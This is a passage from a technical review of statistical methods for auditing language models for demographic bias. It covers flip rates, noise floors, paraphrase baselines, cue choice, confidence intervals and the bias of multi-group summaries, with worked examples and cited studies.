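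The cutoff is even less reliable because d depends on the number of runs. The formula above gives d = 0.045 for a single run of Llama-3.2 3B. The study aggregated five runs and reported 0.098, which is about what we would get by averaging each statement's results across runs before calculating d, since averaging reduces the standard deviation. If the researchers did this, a sixth run would probably have raised d to about 0.107 and put the model over the cutoff without any change in its behaviour.

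The conditional rates create the opposite impression, of an imbalance where there is none. When the speaker's title changed from neutral to male, Llama-3.2 3B flipped 23.1% of its verdicts. Its net differences between neutral and female and between male and female are both 2.2 points, so the net difference between neutral and male must be about zero, with about 11.6% of statements flipping each way. Yet the model changed 33.9% of its "true" verdicts to "false", which on its own could suggest strong suspicion of men. Since those changes made up 11.6% of all statements, only about 34% of the neutral verdicts were "true". The other 66% were "false", and about 17.5% of those changed to "true". The conditional rates differ by a factor of two only because the model says "false" about twice as often as "true".

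### Money amounts are different

Language models also give advice in numbers, such as what salary to ask for. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested nine models with 39,150 prompts about pay and prices in the Indian technology sector. They kept qualifications and other details the same and changed one of 87 identifiers, covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural location. To compare two answers S_a and S_b, they divided the gap by the average:

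Δ% = |S_a − S_b| / [(S_a + S_b)/2] × 100

If a model suggests a salary of ₹1.0 million to one person and ₹1.2 million to another, Δ% is 0.2/1.1 = 18.2%. The average across the nine models was 20.2%. For a single pair, that would mean the larger amount was about 22% above the smaller. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest average (8.1%) and Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, had the highest (37.9%).

This divisor suits amounts of money such as salaries, which have a natural zero, no upper limit and no opposite outcome to count instead. The result therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice like the one between counting acceptances and counting rejections. The divisor also allows comparisons between a graduate's salary and a senior engineer's.

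A single yes-or-no decision has no such scale. If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, every flip gives Δ% = 1/0.5 = 200%, two yeses give 0%, and two noes give 0/0, which is undefined. The average depends on how the auditor treats the undefined pairs, but either way it is double an existing measure and adds no information. If the 580 pairs with two noes count as zero, the average for the hiring example is 24%, twice the flip rate. If the auditor leaves them out, it is 57%, twice the Jaccard distance.

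An auditor can instead apply the formula to the two selection rates, which gives the 11% from the start of this section. This measures the gap between two averages, whereas *RupeeBias* calculates individual gaps and reports their average. Suppose a model suggests ₹1.0 million to a woman and ₹1.2 million to a man for one job, and the reverse for another. The women's and men's average salaries are equal, but the average Δ% is 18.2% because Δ%, like a flip rate, counts changes in both directions.

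Nair and colleagues therefore add Kendall's W, which measures how consistently the identifiers rank in the same order across prompts. It is 1 when the order is always the same and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest average gaps but the least consistent order. Claude Opus 4.7 had a moderate average gap (12.0%) and the most consistent order, so its smaller gaps affected the same groups more regularly.

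They also report how often Δ% exceeds 10%, which changes which model looks best. Δ% exceeded 10% in about 19% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 25% for Gemini 3 Flash, but Haiku's average gap was larger (11.8% against 8.1%) because its large gaps were bigger. This distinction disappears for yes-or-no decisions, because every flip is the same size.

Even with numerical answers, the average can be the wrong divisor. One of the four tasks in *RupeeBias* asks what percentage raise an engineer should expect. Raises of 8% and 10% differ by 22% on this measure, but the resulting salaries differ by less than 2%. The raise task produced the largest gaps for most of the models, perhaps partly because the denominators are small.

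## How much of a gap comes from noise or wording?

Some flips in any audit have nothing to do with a person's group. A model may also change its answer when an auditor repeats a prompt unchanged or rewords it without changing its meaning. The flip rate in these tests is called the noise floor. It raises every group's flip rate and distorts some comparisons between groups far more than others.

### Repeating the prompt

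Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with a model that triages a patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs and documents its decisions. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing a word, recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run, and compared every pair of runs of the same case. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

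If k of R runs on a case give a yes, k(R − k) of the R(R − 1)/2 pairs of runs disagree. For example, three yeses in ten runs give 21 disagreements in 45 pairs, or 47%. A case that always gets the same answer adds nothing to the noise floor, so most of the floor comes from cases where the answers are closely split.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose its most probable word every time, but does not always remove the noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, this setting cut the flip rate on repeated prompts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The study attributes the remaining flips to rounding differences and to how the provider groups requests. *EQUITRIAGE* estimated its noise floor by running 500 patient descriptions twice at temperature zero, but used a different provider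 from its main test, so the estimate may not apply to its main results.

Another option is to run each prompt several times and take the majority answer. Using five runs per answer lowered the floor by 39% for the main model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested. The floor therefore depends on the settings as well as the model, so an auditor has to measure it with the settings used in the audit.

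### Paraphrasing the prompt

Every demographic edit changes a prompt's wording, and repeating the same prompt does not show how the model reacts to such a change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that auditors should compare each demographic edit with a harmless edit of the same size.

One study used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding those where gender matters clinically. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%. The gap is about seven questions and was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but significant difference (p = 0.04).

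The size of the paraphrase matters because larger edits cause more flips. In a separate test, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens (words or parts of words) rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how many tokens each demographic edit changed and told another model to paraphrase the original by the same amount, allowing up to 50 attempts. In a 58-token patient message, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

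They used a bootstrap to test the difference between two flip rates. They drew cases at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, until they had a new dataset of the same size, then recalculated both rates. They did this 10,000 times for the exam questions. The p-value is the share of new datasets in which the demographic edit caused no more flips than the paraphrase. They kept the gender-swapped and paraphrased versions of each case together, so hard cases affected both rates alike.

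The same comparison changed the conclusions of an earlier study. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) used MedPerturb, a dataset of edited patient descriptions, to argue that gender and writing style affect models' treatment decisions more than doctors' decisions. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Llama models with 100 descriptions, three triage questions, four kinds of edit and five measures of change. Of the 120 comparisons with a matched paraphrase, only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added exclamations and emphatic words, so no gender edit had a significant effect.

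Comparing the edits only with repeated runs of the same prompt, and not with a paraphrase, would have led to a different conclusion. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 differed from the original prompt by more than repeated runs did, but 12 of those 14 did not differ significantly from a paraphrase. Some of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from the statistics, because the two tests used different measures and the paraphrase test was stricter.

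A paraphrase can also set the floor too high. Changing "somewhat" to "fairly" is harmless, but a longer rewrite of a patient's complaint may make the patient sound more reliable or the symptom more serious, and a good doctor might react to that too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that small samples limited their medical tests. They detected no effect of gender edits beyond that of rewording, but with 100 descriptions they could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

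The order of the answer options also causes flips that repeated runs cannot detect. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested decision models and ordinary models prompted to answer with a letter. Swapping the first two options in questions about social groups changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. A model can give the same answer on every run and still choose by position, so an auditor who only repeated the prompt would measure a floor of zero.

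### Flips and probabilities

If a model's probability of saying yes falls from 95% to 85%, its most likely answer is still yes, so a flip rate does not register the change. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared probabilities directly. One of their measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the distributions P and Q before and after an edit with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

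Each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For the fall from 95% to 85%, it is 0.02. Every case has its own value, so the researchers could subtract the paraphrase's divergence from the demographic edit's in each case and test whether the average difference was above zero.

In simulations with effects of known size, this test detected moderate effects reliably, while the test on flip rates did hardly better than chance. The difference between the two tests was largest when nearly all the answers were the same. For example, one triage question got a yes in 99 of 100 cases, which left almost no decisions close enough to flip.

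In a test on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of real professional biographies, models had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For Qwen3-32B, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more decisions than a paraphrase did. But a regression that recorded the direction of each change showed that changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, cutting the odds by almost 40%. This rarely changed the decision because the model usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was not significant (p = 0.09), while the divergence and the regression still detected the bias clearly.

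The method can therefore find gender bias, but of these measures only the regression showed its direction. This matters for another of the paper's experiments, in which Yang and colleagues gave two Llama models 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a test of high-stakes decisions, and compared 14 demographic profiles with a 60-year-old white man. Describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds of a yes by 1.0 on average, yet no profile's effect differed significantly from that of a paraphrase.

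All the tests in that comparison measured the size of the changes, not their direction. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while the word "Black" raises them by 1 every time. The changes are equally large, so a test of size may show no difference between the two edits, although only the second consistently favours one group. The DiscrimEval result therefore does not rule out a consistent shift in favour of one group.

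Probabilities also have a practical drawback. Many commercial models do not reveal them, so their auditors have to rely on flips or repeated runs.

### What noise does to a difference and a ratio

Suppose that without noise the cue would flip a share F of the pairs. Noise then reverses the result of each comparison with probability e, turning a match into a flip or a flip into a match. The observed flip rate is

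F(1 − e) + (1 − F)e = e + F(1 − 2e)

If F is zero, the observed rate is e, so e is the noise floor. If noise independently reverses each of the two answers with probability q, the comparison changes when exactly one is reversed, so e = 2q(1 − q). A floor of 10% means that noise reverses about 5.3% of individual answers.

The table applies a floor of 10% to models 1 and 2 from the earlier sections.

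| | Model 1, true | Model 1, observed | Model 2, true | Model 2, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rates, A and B | 4%, 2% | 13.2%, 11.6% | 42%, 40% | 43.6%, 42% |
| Difference | 2 points | 1.6 points | 2 points | 1.6 points |
| Ratio of flip rates | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Ratio of unchanged decisions | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.972 |

The difference is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so it shrinks by a fifth for both models. The ratio of flip rates falls much further for model 1 because the floor is five times group B's true rate. The ratio hardly changes for model 2, where the floor is only a quarter of group B's true rate.

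Noise can therefore make a model look fairer. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.5 for model 1 without noise and 0.88 with it, so noise alone would lift the model above a threshold of 0.8. A developer could improve the score by raising the temperature. At e = 50%, every observed flip rate is 50%, and all the measures in the table show equality.

### What noise does to the direction of flips

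If noise reverses yeses and noes equally often, it adds about as many flips against A as against B. The extra flips mostly cancel in the net difference but remain in any measure that uses the total number of flips. The table shows how a 10% floor changes the earlier example of 1,000 hiring pairs, which had 80 flips against A and 40 against B.

| Measure | Without noise | With a floor of 10% |
|---|---|---|
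| Flip rate | 12% | 19.6% |
| Net difference | 4 points | 3.6 points |
| Direction ratio | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| Net direction | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Cohen's d | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Jaccard distance | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| One minus kappa | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The net difference is the most stable measure because noise only multiplies it by 1 − 2q, which is 0.89 here. Noise makes the direction ratio look more even but makes the Jaccard distance and one minus kappa look worse, so an auditor comparing a noisy model with a less noisy one can reach opposite conclusions from the same flips, depending on the measure.

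If the auditor ignores its sign, Cohen's d will also usually be above zero when a cue has no effect, because random variation almost always moves the average change slightly away from zero. *Plausible but Not Valid* estimated from repeated runs that noise alone produces an average d of about 0.09 with 100 respondents.

### Correcting for the floor

An auditor who knows the floor can subtract it from each flip rate, divide each rate by it, or solve the formula for the true rate:

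F = (observed rate − e)/(1 − 2e)

For model 1, these corrections give different results.

| Correction | A | B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 11.6% | 1.6 points | 1.14 |
| Subtract the floor | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.6 points | 2.00 |
| Divide by the floor | 1.32 | 1.16 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| Solve for F | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 2.00 |

Subtracting the floor from both groups' rates restores the ratio, because the factor 1 − 2e that remains in each rate cancels. The difference is still multiplied by that factor, so it stays too small. Dividing by the floor corrects neither the ratio nor the difference. It shows how many times as often the model flips as it would by chance, which is useful for one group's rate but not for a gap between groups. Solving for F corrects both the difference and the ratio.

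The corrected ratio is very sensitive to errors in the floor, though. If the true floor is 10%, an estimate of 9% gives a corrected ratio of 1.6, and an estimate of 11% gives 3.7. The corrected difference stays between 1.9 and 2.1 points in both cases. With an estimate of 12%, group B's corrected flip rate is negative and the ratio is meaningless.

The correction can also change which model looks worse. On the medical exam questions, the flip rate after a gender swap was 14.9% for the smaller model and 7.4% for the larger one. If we treat the paraphrase rates as floors, the gender cue itself accounts for flips on roughly 1% of questions for the smaller model and 1.5% for the larger one. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the models, but the raw rates would have been misleading.

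### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers, that noise is equally likely to reverse any comparison, and that the floor is the same for both groups. The exam questions had four options, so the estimates above are only approximate. If one group's cases are harder, its floor will probably be higher, so the auditor needs a separate floor for each group.

The assumption about equal noise is the least realistic, because some cases are close calls and others are not. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive a formula that does not need it. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that a given case gets a yes in the A and B versions. The probability that two independent runs, one of each version, give different answers is

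p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A) = ½[2p_A(1 − p_A) + 2p_B(1 − p_B)] + (p_A − p_B)²

The term in square brackets is the sum of the two versions' floors, so the expected flip rate is the average of the two floors plus the square of the cue's effect. The earlier formula is the special case in which every answer has a preferred value and noise reverses it with the same probability q.

Because of the squaring, small effects barely raise the flip rate above the floor. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of an interview under an A name and 60% under a B name. The floors are 50% and 48%, and the expected flip rate is 50%, only one percentage point above their average. If the auditor measured the floor on the A version alone, the excess would be zero, whereas the net difference would still show the full 10-point increase in the chance of an interview.

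A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing whether more flips go against one group than the other, which requires only one run of each version per case. This test can miss effects that favour group A in some cases and group B in others.

### Naming a group can change the result

Repeated runs and paraphrases help with random noise, but a cue can also push a model's answers in one direction for reasons unrelated to how the model treats the group. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in tests that state a person's race. The researchers inserted words for six racial groups into sentences from three datasets, such as neutral job descriptions, and asked models to label each sentence positive, neutral or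 negative. Many models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when they were about White people than when they were about most other groups. Several models showed a similar pattern for sentences about African Americans.

The researchers suggest that these results come from a habit of English writing called markedness. Writers tend to mention race when a person is not White and omit it when the person is, so "a Black president" is a more familiar phrase than "a White president". A model may react to the odd wording instead of the group. The researchers doubt the face-value reading, that the models are prejudiced against White people.

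This explanation is plausible but unproven. In its favour, Kohankhaki and colleagues found similar patterns for the words "heterosexual" and "male", which writers also tend to leave out. To test it properly, they would have to train a model from scratch on text that mentions every group's race equally often. The effect may also be weaker in current models. Averaged over the three datasets, the gap between the highest and lowest group rates of wrongly negative labels was 21 percentage points for Llama-2-13B but 2 points for the newer Llama-3-8B.

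Some measures can spread the distortion to other groups. Kohankhaki and colleagues subtract the average rate of all six groups from each group's rate. If odd wording adds 6 points to the White rate and nothing to the others, the average rises by 1 point. The White gap then rises by 5 points and every other group's gap falls by 1 point, so those groups appear better off although the model treats them no differently.

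Flip rates measured against a neutral version can have the same problem. Changing "a CEO" to "a White CEO" adds an unusual word as well as a race. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing both versions to see how much the label itself matters, but warn that "a CEO" does not stand only for White people. They also suggest using texts by writers whose groups are known from other records, so no label has to be added.

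### When another cue reverses the gap

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tested the choice of cue on a larger scale, with 14.8 million prompts asking three models for medical, salary or legal advice. The researchers signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and signalled gender in the same ways except through dialect. For each cue, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, and the average for women by the average for men.

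In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. This also happened with gender gaps in eight of the nine combinations. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the Black/White ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02. Given how often that model answered yes, this is a gap of roughly one percentage point in either direction.

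More runs would not have resolved the disagreement between cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* reports that GPT-5.2's share of yes answers to medical questions ranged from 72% to 92% across cue conditions, while the standard deviation between runs of the average for any one condition was at most 1.3 percentage points. An auditor who repeated every prompt but used only one cue would get a precise answer that another cue might contradict.

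One reason for the disagreement is that the cues differ in how clearly they signal race. Asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99% of prompts with an explicit label, 9% to 36% of those with names, and fewer than 1% of those with earlier conversations. Cues also change other features of the prompt. OLMo2-7B never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower than for the same request in standard English. The model seems to have reacted to the dialect itself. An employer or bank might still consider this difference unfair to Black users, but a test that uses names would not detect it.

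### Which measures the cue distorts most

Random noise pulls most comparisons between groups towards equality, but a distorted cue can push them either way. Suppose the cue for group B in the 1,000 hiring pairs contains an odd phrase, and because of it B loses the interview in 50 pairs where both names would otherwise have got one. Flips against B rise from 40 to 90, while flips against A stay at 80. The net difference changes from 4 points against A to 1 point against B, and the direction ratio falls from 2.0 to 0.89. The flip rate rises from 12% to 17% and the Jaccard distance from 0.29 to 0.40, but readers can't tell from either measure that the group that appears disadvantaged has changed from A to B.

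Random noise therefore distorts the net difference less than it distorts the other measures, but a one-sided cue can reverse the difference's sign. The ratio of the two groups' selection rates has the same problem, because it crosses 1 exactly when the difference crosses zero.

When flip rates are measured against a neutral version, odd wording distorts the ratio most if both rates are low. Suppose it adds 3 percentage points to group A's flip rate. The difference rises from 2 to 5 points for both models, but the ratio rises from 2.0 to 3.5 for model 1 and only from 1.05 to 1.13 for model 2. A paraphrase of equal length might not reveal the problem, because it matches the number of changed words but not how unusual they are.

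*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* recommends testing several realistic cues and reporting each result and the range, instead of a single average. If the range includes gaps in both directions, an auditor cannot state which group the model favours without also stating which cue revealed the user's group.

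## How do small samples and many groups affect each measure?

An audit tests only some of the cases a model could face. A different sample would give somewhat different flip rates, even if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. This sampling error affects differences and ratios in different ways. Comparing more than two groups also makes it more likely that sampling error alone will produce a large gap between some pair of them.

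### Intervals for a difference and a ratio

Auditors usually express sampling error as a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of audits. For the difference between two flip rates, with n_A and n_B pairs in the two groups, the simplest interval is

(F_A − F_B) ± 1.96 × √[F_A(1 − F_A)/n_A + F_B(1 − F_B)/n_B]

The square root of an estimate's variance is its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting intervals based on the standard error for language models' test scores, which researchers have often published without any measure of uncertainty.

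For a ratio, the auditor calculates an interval for the logarithm and then converts both ends back. With k_A and k_B for the numbers of flips, it is

log(F_A/F_B) ± 1.96 × √(1/k_A − 1/n_A + 1/k_B − 1/n_B)

*An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* derives this standard error from a large-sample approximation. The table applies both formulas to the invented models 1 and 2 from earlier, with 1,000 independent pairs per group.

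| | Model 1 (4% and 2%) | Model 2 (42% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval | 0.5 to 3.5 points | −2.3 to 6.3 points |
| Ratio | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| 95% interval | 1.2 to 3.4 | 0.95 to 1.17 |

The 2-point gap is good evidence of inequality in model 1, but in model 2 it could easily be chance. The difference is less precise for model 2 because yes-or-no outcomes vary most when their probability is close to 50%. The ratio is less precise for model 1 because its precision depends mainly on the number of flips, which is only 60 for model 1 but 820 for model 2. An audit that finds few flips can therefore estimate the difference much more precisely than the ratio.

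With only 100 pairs per group, model 1 would have four flips for A and two for B. The interval for the difference would run from −2.7 to 6.7 points and the interval for the ratio from 0.37 to 10.7.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) warn that neither formula performs well unless the sample is large, and that better ones exist. The problem is most obvious when neither group has any flips, because the formula for the difference then gives an interval from 0 to 0, even with ten pairs per group. It is more informative to work out which flip rates the result rules out. If a group's true rate were 3%, the chance of no flips in 100 pairs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 100 pairs without a flip are evidence only against rates above roughly 3%.

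### When groups share prompts

Both formulas assume that the groups' pairs are separate samples. This is reasonable when the groups have different records, as the white and Black patients in *EQUITRIAGE* do. But many audits put every group's names on the same résumés. A borderline résumé is likely to flip with either group's name, so a sample with many borderline résumés raises both flip rates. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels this shared error, so a formula for separate samples makes the interval too wide.

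Suppose model 2's rates come from one set of 1,000 prompts, each with a neutral, an A and a B version. Compared with the neutral version, 370 prompts flip with both cues, 50 flip only with A's and 30 only with B's. The flip rates are still 42% and 40%, but only the last 80 prompts contribute to the gap. With u = 5% and v = 3% for the shares that flip with one cue only, the interval is

(u − v) ± 1.96 × √{[u + v − (u − v)²]/n}

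This gives an interval of 0.3 to 3.7 points, where the formula for separate samples gave −2.3 to 6.3. The corresponding formula for the ratio gives 1.01 to 1.10. The same two flip rates are now evidence of a real but small gap. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, which covers ratios of this kind in medical studies, cautions that published p-values for them may not often be based on the correct standard error.

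McNemar's test is the usual significance test for shared prompts. If the two cues had the same effect, each of the 80 prompts that flipped with only one cue would be equally likely to flip with A's or B's. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would then occur about 3% of the time.

The same test works when flips are sorted by which group they hurt. In the example with 1,000 hiring pairs, 80 flips went against A and 40 against B. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 audits. The 95% interval is 1.9 to 6.1 points for the net difference and 1.4 to 2.9 for the direction ratio. An auditor who treated the A and B versions as separate samples would get an interval of −0.2 to 8.2 points for the net difference, and might wrongly conclude that the names had no effect.

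McNemar's test ignores prompts that produce no flip, so a large audit with few flips still provides little evidence about direction. Four flips give a p-value of at least 0.125, even if they all hurt the same group, and at least six are needed to get below 0.05. Bellibatlu and colleagues' pilot, with four patient descriptions, was therefore too small to detect anything. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description also changed 5 of 24.

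### Many pairs from few prompts

Some audits get 1,000 pairs by combining 100 résumés with ten pairs of names. These pairs are not independent. In the worst case, all ten pairs from a résumé give the same result, and the audit has only as much information as 100 independent pairs. Model 1's interval for the difference would then be −2.7 to 6.7 points, but a formula that treats all 1,000 pairs as independent would give 0.5 to 3.5.

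Miller measured the effect on three standard tests in which several questions share a passage or translate the same problem. Allowing for this made standard errors 1.1 times as large on one test, 1.9 times on another and 3 times on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

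The usual remedy is a bootstrap like the one Yang and colleagues used. The auditor resamples whole résumés, keeping all the names, paraphrases and repeated runs of each one together, recalculates the measure each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method needs no special formula, so it also works for normalised measures such as the Jaccard distance. Libraries such as *evalci* (2026) calculate paired and clustered intervals automatically for language-model tests. Resampling cannot make up for missing flips, though, because if the original audit has none, the new samples won't have any either.

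### How many pairs an audit needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

For separate samples, n is the number of pairs per group and V is F_A(1 − F_A) + F_B(1 − F_B). Detecting the 2-point gap takes about 1,140 pairs per group for model 1 and about 9,500 for model 2. If model 2's groups share prompts as in the example above, V falls to 0.0796 and about 1,560 prompts are enough.

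A target for the ratio has the opposite pattern. Flip rates of 5% and 4% have the same ratio as rates of 50% and 40%, but distinguishing 5% from 4% takes about 6,700 pairs per group, compared with about 385 for 50% and 40%. An auditor applying a ratio limit therefore needs a far larger audit for a model that rarely flips than for one that flips often.

These calculations need an estimate of the flip rates, and a small pilot estimates them poorly. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated how many cases they would need to expect 25 flips from noise alone. They got 184 using the noise floor from four patient descriptions, and 289 using the floor from sixteen.

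### Summaries for several groups

Six groups form 15 pairs, so auditors usually report a summary instead of every comparison. The table shows four common summaries for three invented sets of flip rates. The variance is the sum of each group's squared distance from the average rate, divided by one less than the number of groups.

| Flip rates of four groups | Largest minus smallest | Smallest over largest | Average gap over all pairs | Variance (squared points) |
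|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 3%, 3%, 2% | 2 points | 0.5 | 1.0 point | 0.67 |
| 4%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 2 points | 0.5 | 1.0 point | 1.00 |
| 4%, 4%, 2%, 2% | 2 points | 0.5 | 1.3 points | 1.33 |

The largest-minus-smallest gap and the smallest-over-largest ratio depend only on the two extreme groups, so they can be the same whether one group has a high flip rate or two do. The average gap and the variance use every group, but they can hide a single badly affected group among many groups with similar flip rates. If nineteen groups have a flip rate of 2% and one has 12%, the largest gap is 10 points but the average gap is 1 point.

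Some auditors compare every group with a single reference group instead. The choice of reference affects the precision of the gaps as well as their size, because the reference group's sampling error enters every comparison. Suppose all the groups have a true flip rate of 4%, but the reference group has only 100 pairs and happens to have two flips. Every other group will then seem to flip about twice as often. Choosing the reference after seeing the results is worse, because if an auditor picks the group with the lowest rate, the largest gap from the reference is the same as the largest-minus-smallest gap.

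Another summary is the share of prompts on which the groups' decisions are not unanimous. This share rises with the number of groups, because each extra version could receive a different decision. With three versions and a yes-or-no decision, it is exactly 1.5 times the average pairwise flip rate, because when one decision differs from the other two, two of the three pairs differ. This accounts for the gap between the two rates that the fact-checking study reported for Llama-3.2 3B.

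A whole set of versions can still be a useful unit of analysis. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) samples sets of prompts that differ only by group and calculates high-confidence bounds on the probability that a model's responses to such a set are unbiased. The bounds apply to the kind of prompts sampled, and an audit with more groups would be a harder test.

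### Why equal groups look unequal

Sampling error widens the spread of the groups' measured flip rates. Suppose six groups have the same true flip rate. The table shows the lowest and highest rates an auditor would find on average by sampling each group separately, and the gap and ratio between them.

| True rate of all six groups | Pairs per group | Lowest and highest measured rates | Gap | Ratio |
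|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 | 1.7% and 6.6% | 4.9 points | 0.26 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 3.2% and 4.8% | 1.6 points | 0.67 |
| 40% | 100 | 33.8% and 46.2% | 12.4 points | 0.73 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 38.0% and 42.0% | 3.9 points | 0.91 |

Chance produces larger differences between groups when flips are common, but more extreme ratios when flips are rare. A model with a true flip rate of 4% in every group would usually fail a ratio limit of 0.8, even with 1,000 pairs in each of the six groups.

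Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six summaries, including the largest gap, the ratio of the largest rate to the smallest, the average distance from the mean and the variance. All six were too high on average. For the variance, they derive the size of the error exactly:

expected variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

One simulation split 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, and the error grew with the number of groups. The reason depends on the summary. Adding groups directly increases the error in the largest gap, because extreme values become more likely. It increases the error in the variance only because each group gets smaller. If group size stays fixed, adding groups does not raise the expected error of the variance or of the average gap over pairs.

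This can mislead an auditor who compares two kinds of inequality. In an example from Lum and colleagues, a company checks a spam filter across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If the true inequality is the same for both and users divide evenly among the groups, the filter will tend to look more unequal by language because the language groups are smaller.

The remedy is to subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance and report zero if the result is negative. For measured flip rates of 4%, 4%, 2% and 2%, the variance is 1.33 squared percentage points. With 1,000 pairs per group, the average squared standard error is 0.29, so the corrected variance is 1.04. With 100 pairs per group, it is 2.9, so the corrected variance is zero and the audit provides no evidence that the groups differ.

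Calculating an interval for the corrected variance requires a larger correction. Resampling adds random error to the error already in the data, so even the corrected variance is too high in the new samples. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both errors, which nearly doubles the original correction. They tested this on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

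| Groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal true rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal true rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, different true rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, different true rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. Lum and colleagues also trained a model to predict high incomes from real US census records and compared the share of high earners it identified in each group. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear inequality by race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data.

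The correction estimates each group's standard error from that group's measured rate, so a group with no flips gets a standard error of zero and contributes nothing to the correction. The same problem affects any group with a single pair, because its rate is always 0% or 100%. The correction also assumes that the groups have separate samples. When groups share prompts, part of the sampling error moves all their rates together instead of spreading them apart, so subtracting all the sampling error removes too much.

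### Six groups against two runs

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they found a related mistake in their own work. They had written short invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, with no demographic details. They made six versions of each profile by adding a name typical of a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman, then asked a model for a yes-or-no decision and a score for each version. They measured each profile's spread, which is the highest of its six scores minus the lowest.

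An early draft compared this spread with the gap between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which the researchers took as evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that a model with no group effect would produce nearly the same ratio.

Let G(x) be the probability that a score is at most x. If k scores come from the same distribution, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is

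E[R_k] = ∫ [1 − G(x)^k − (1 − G(x))^k] dx

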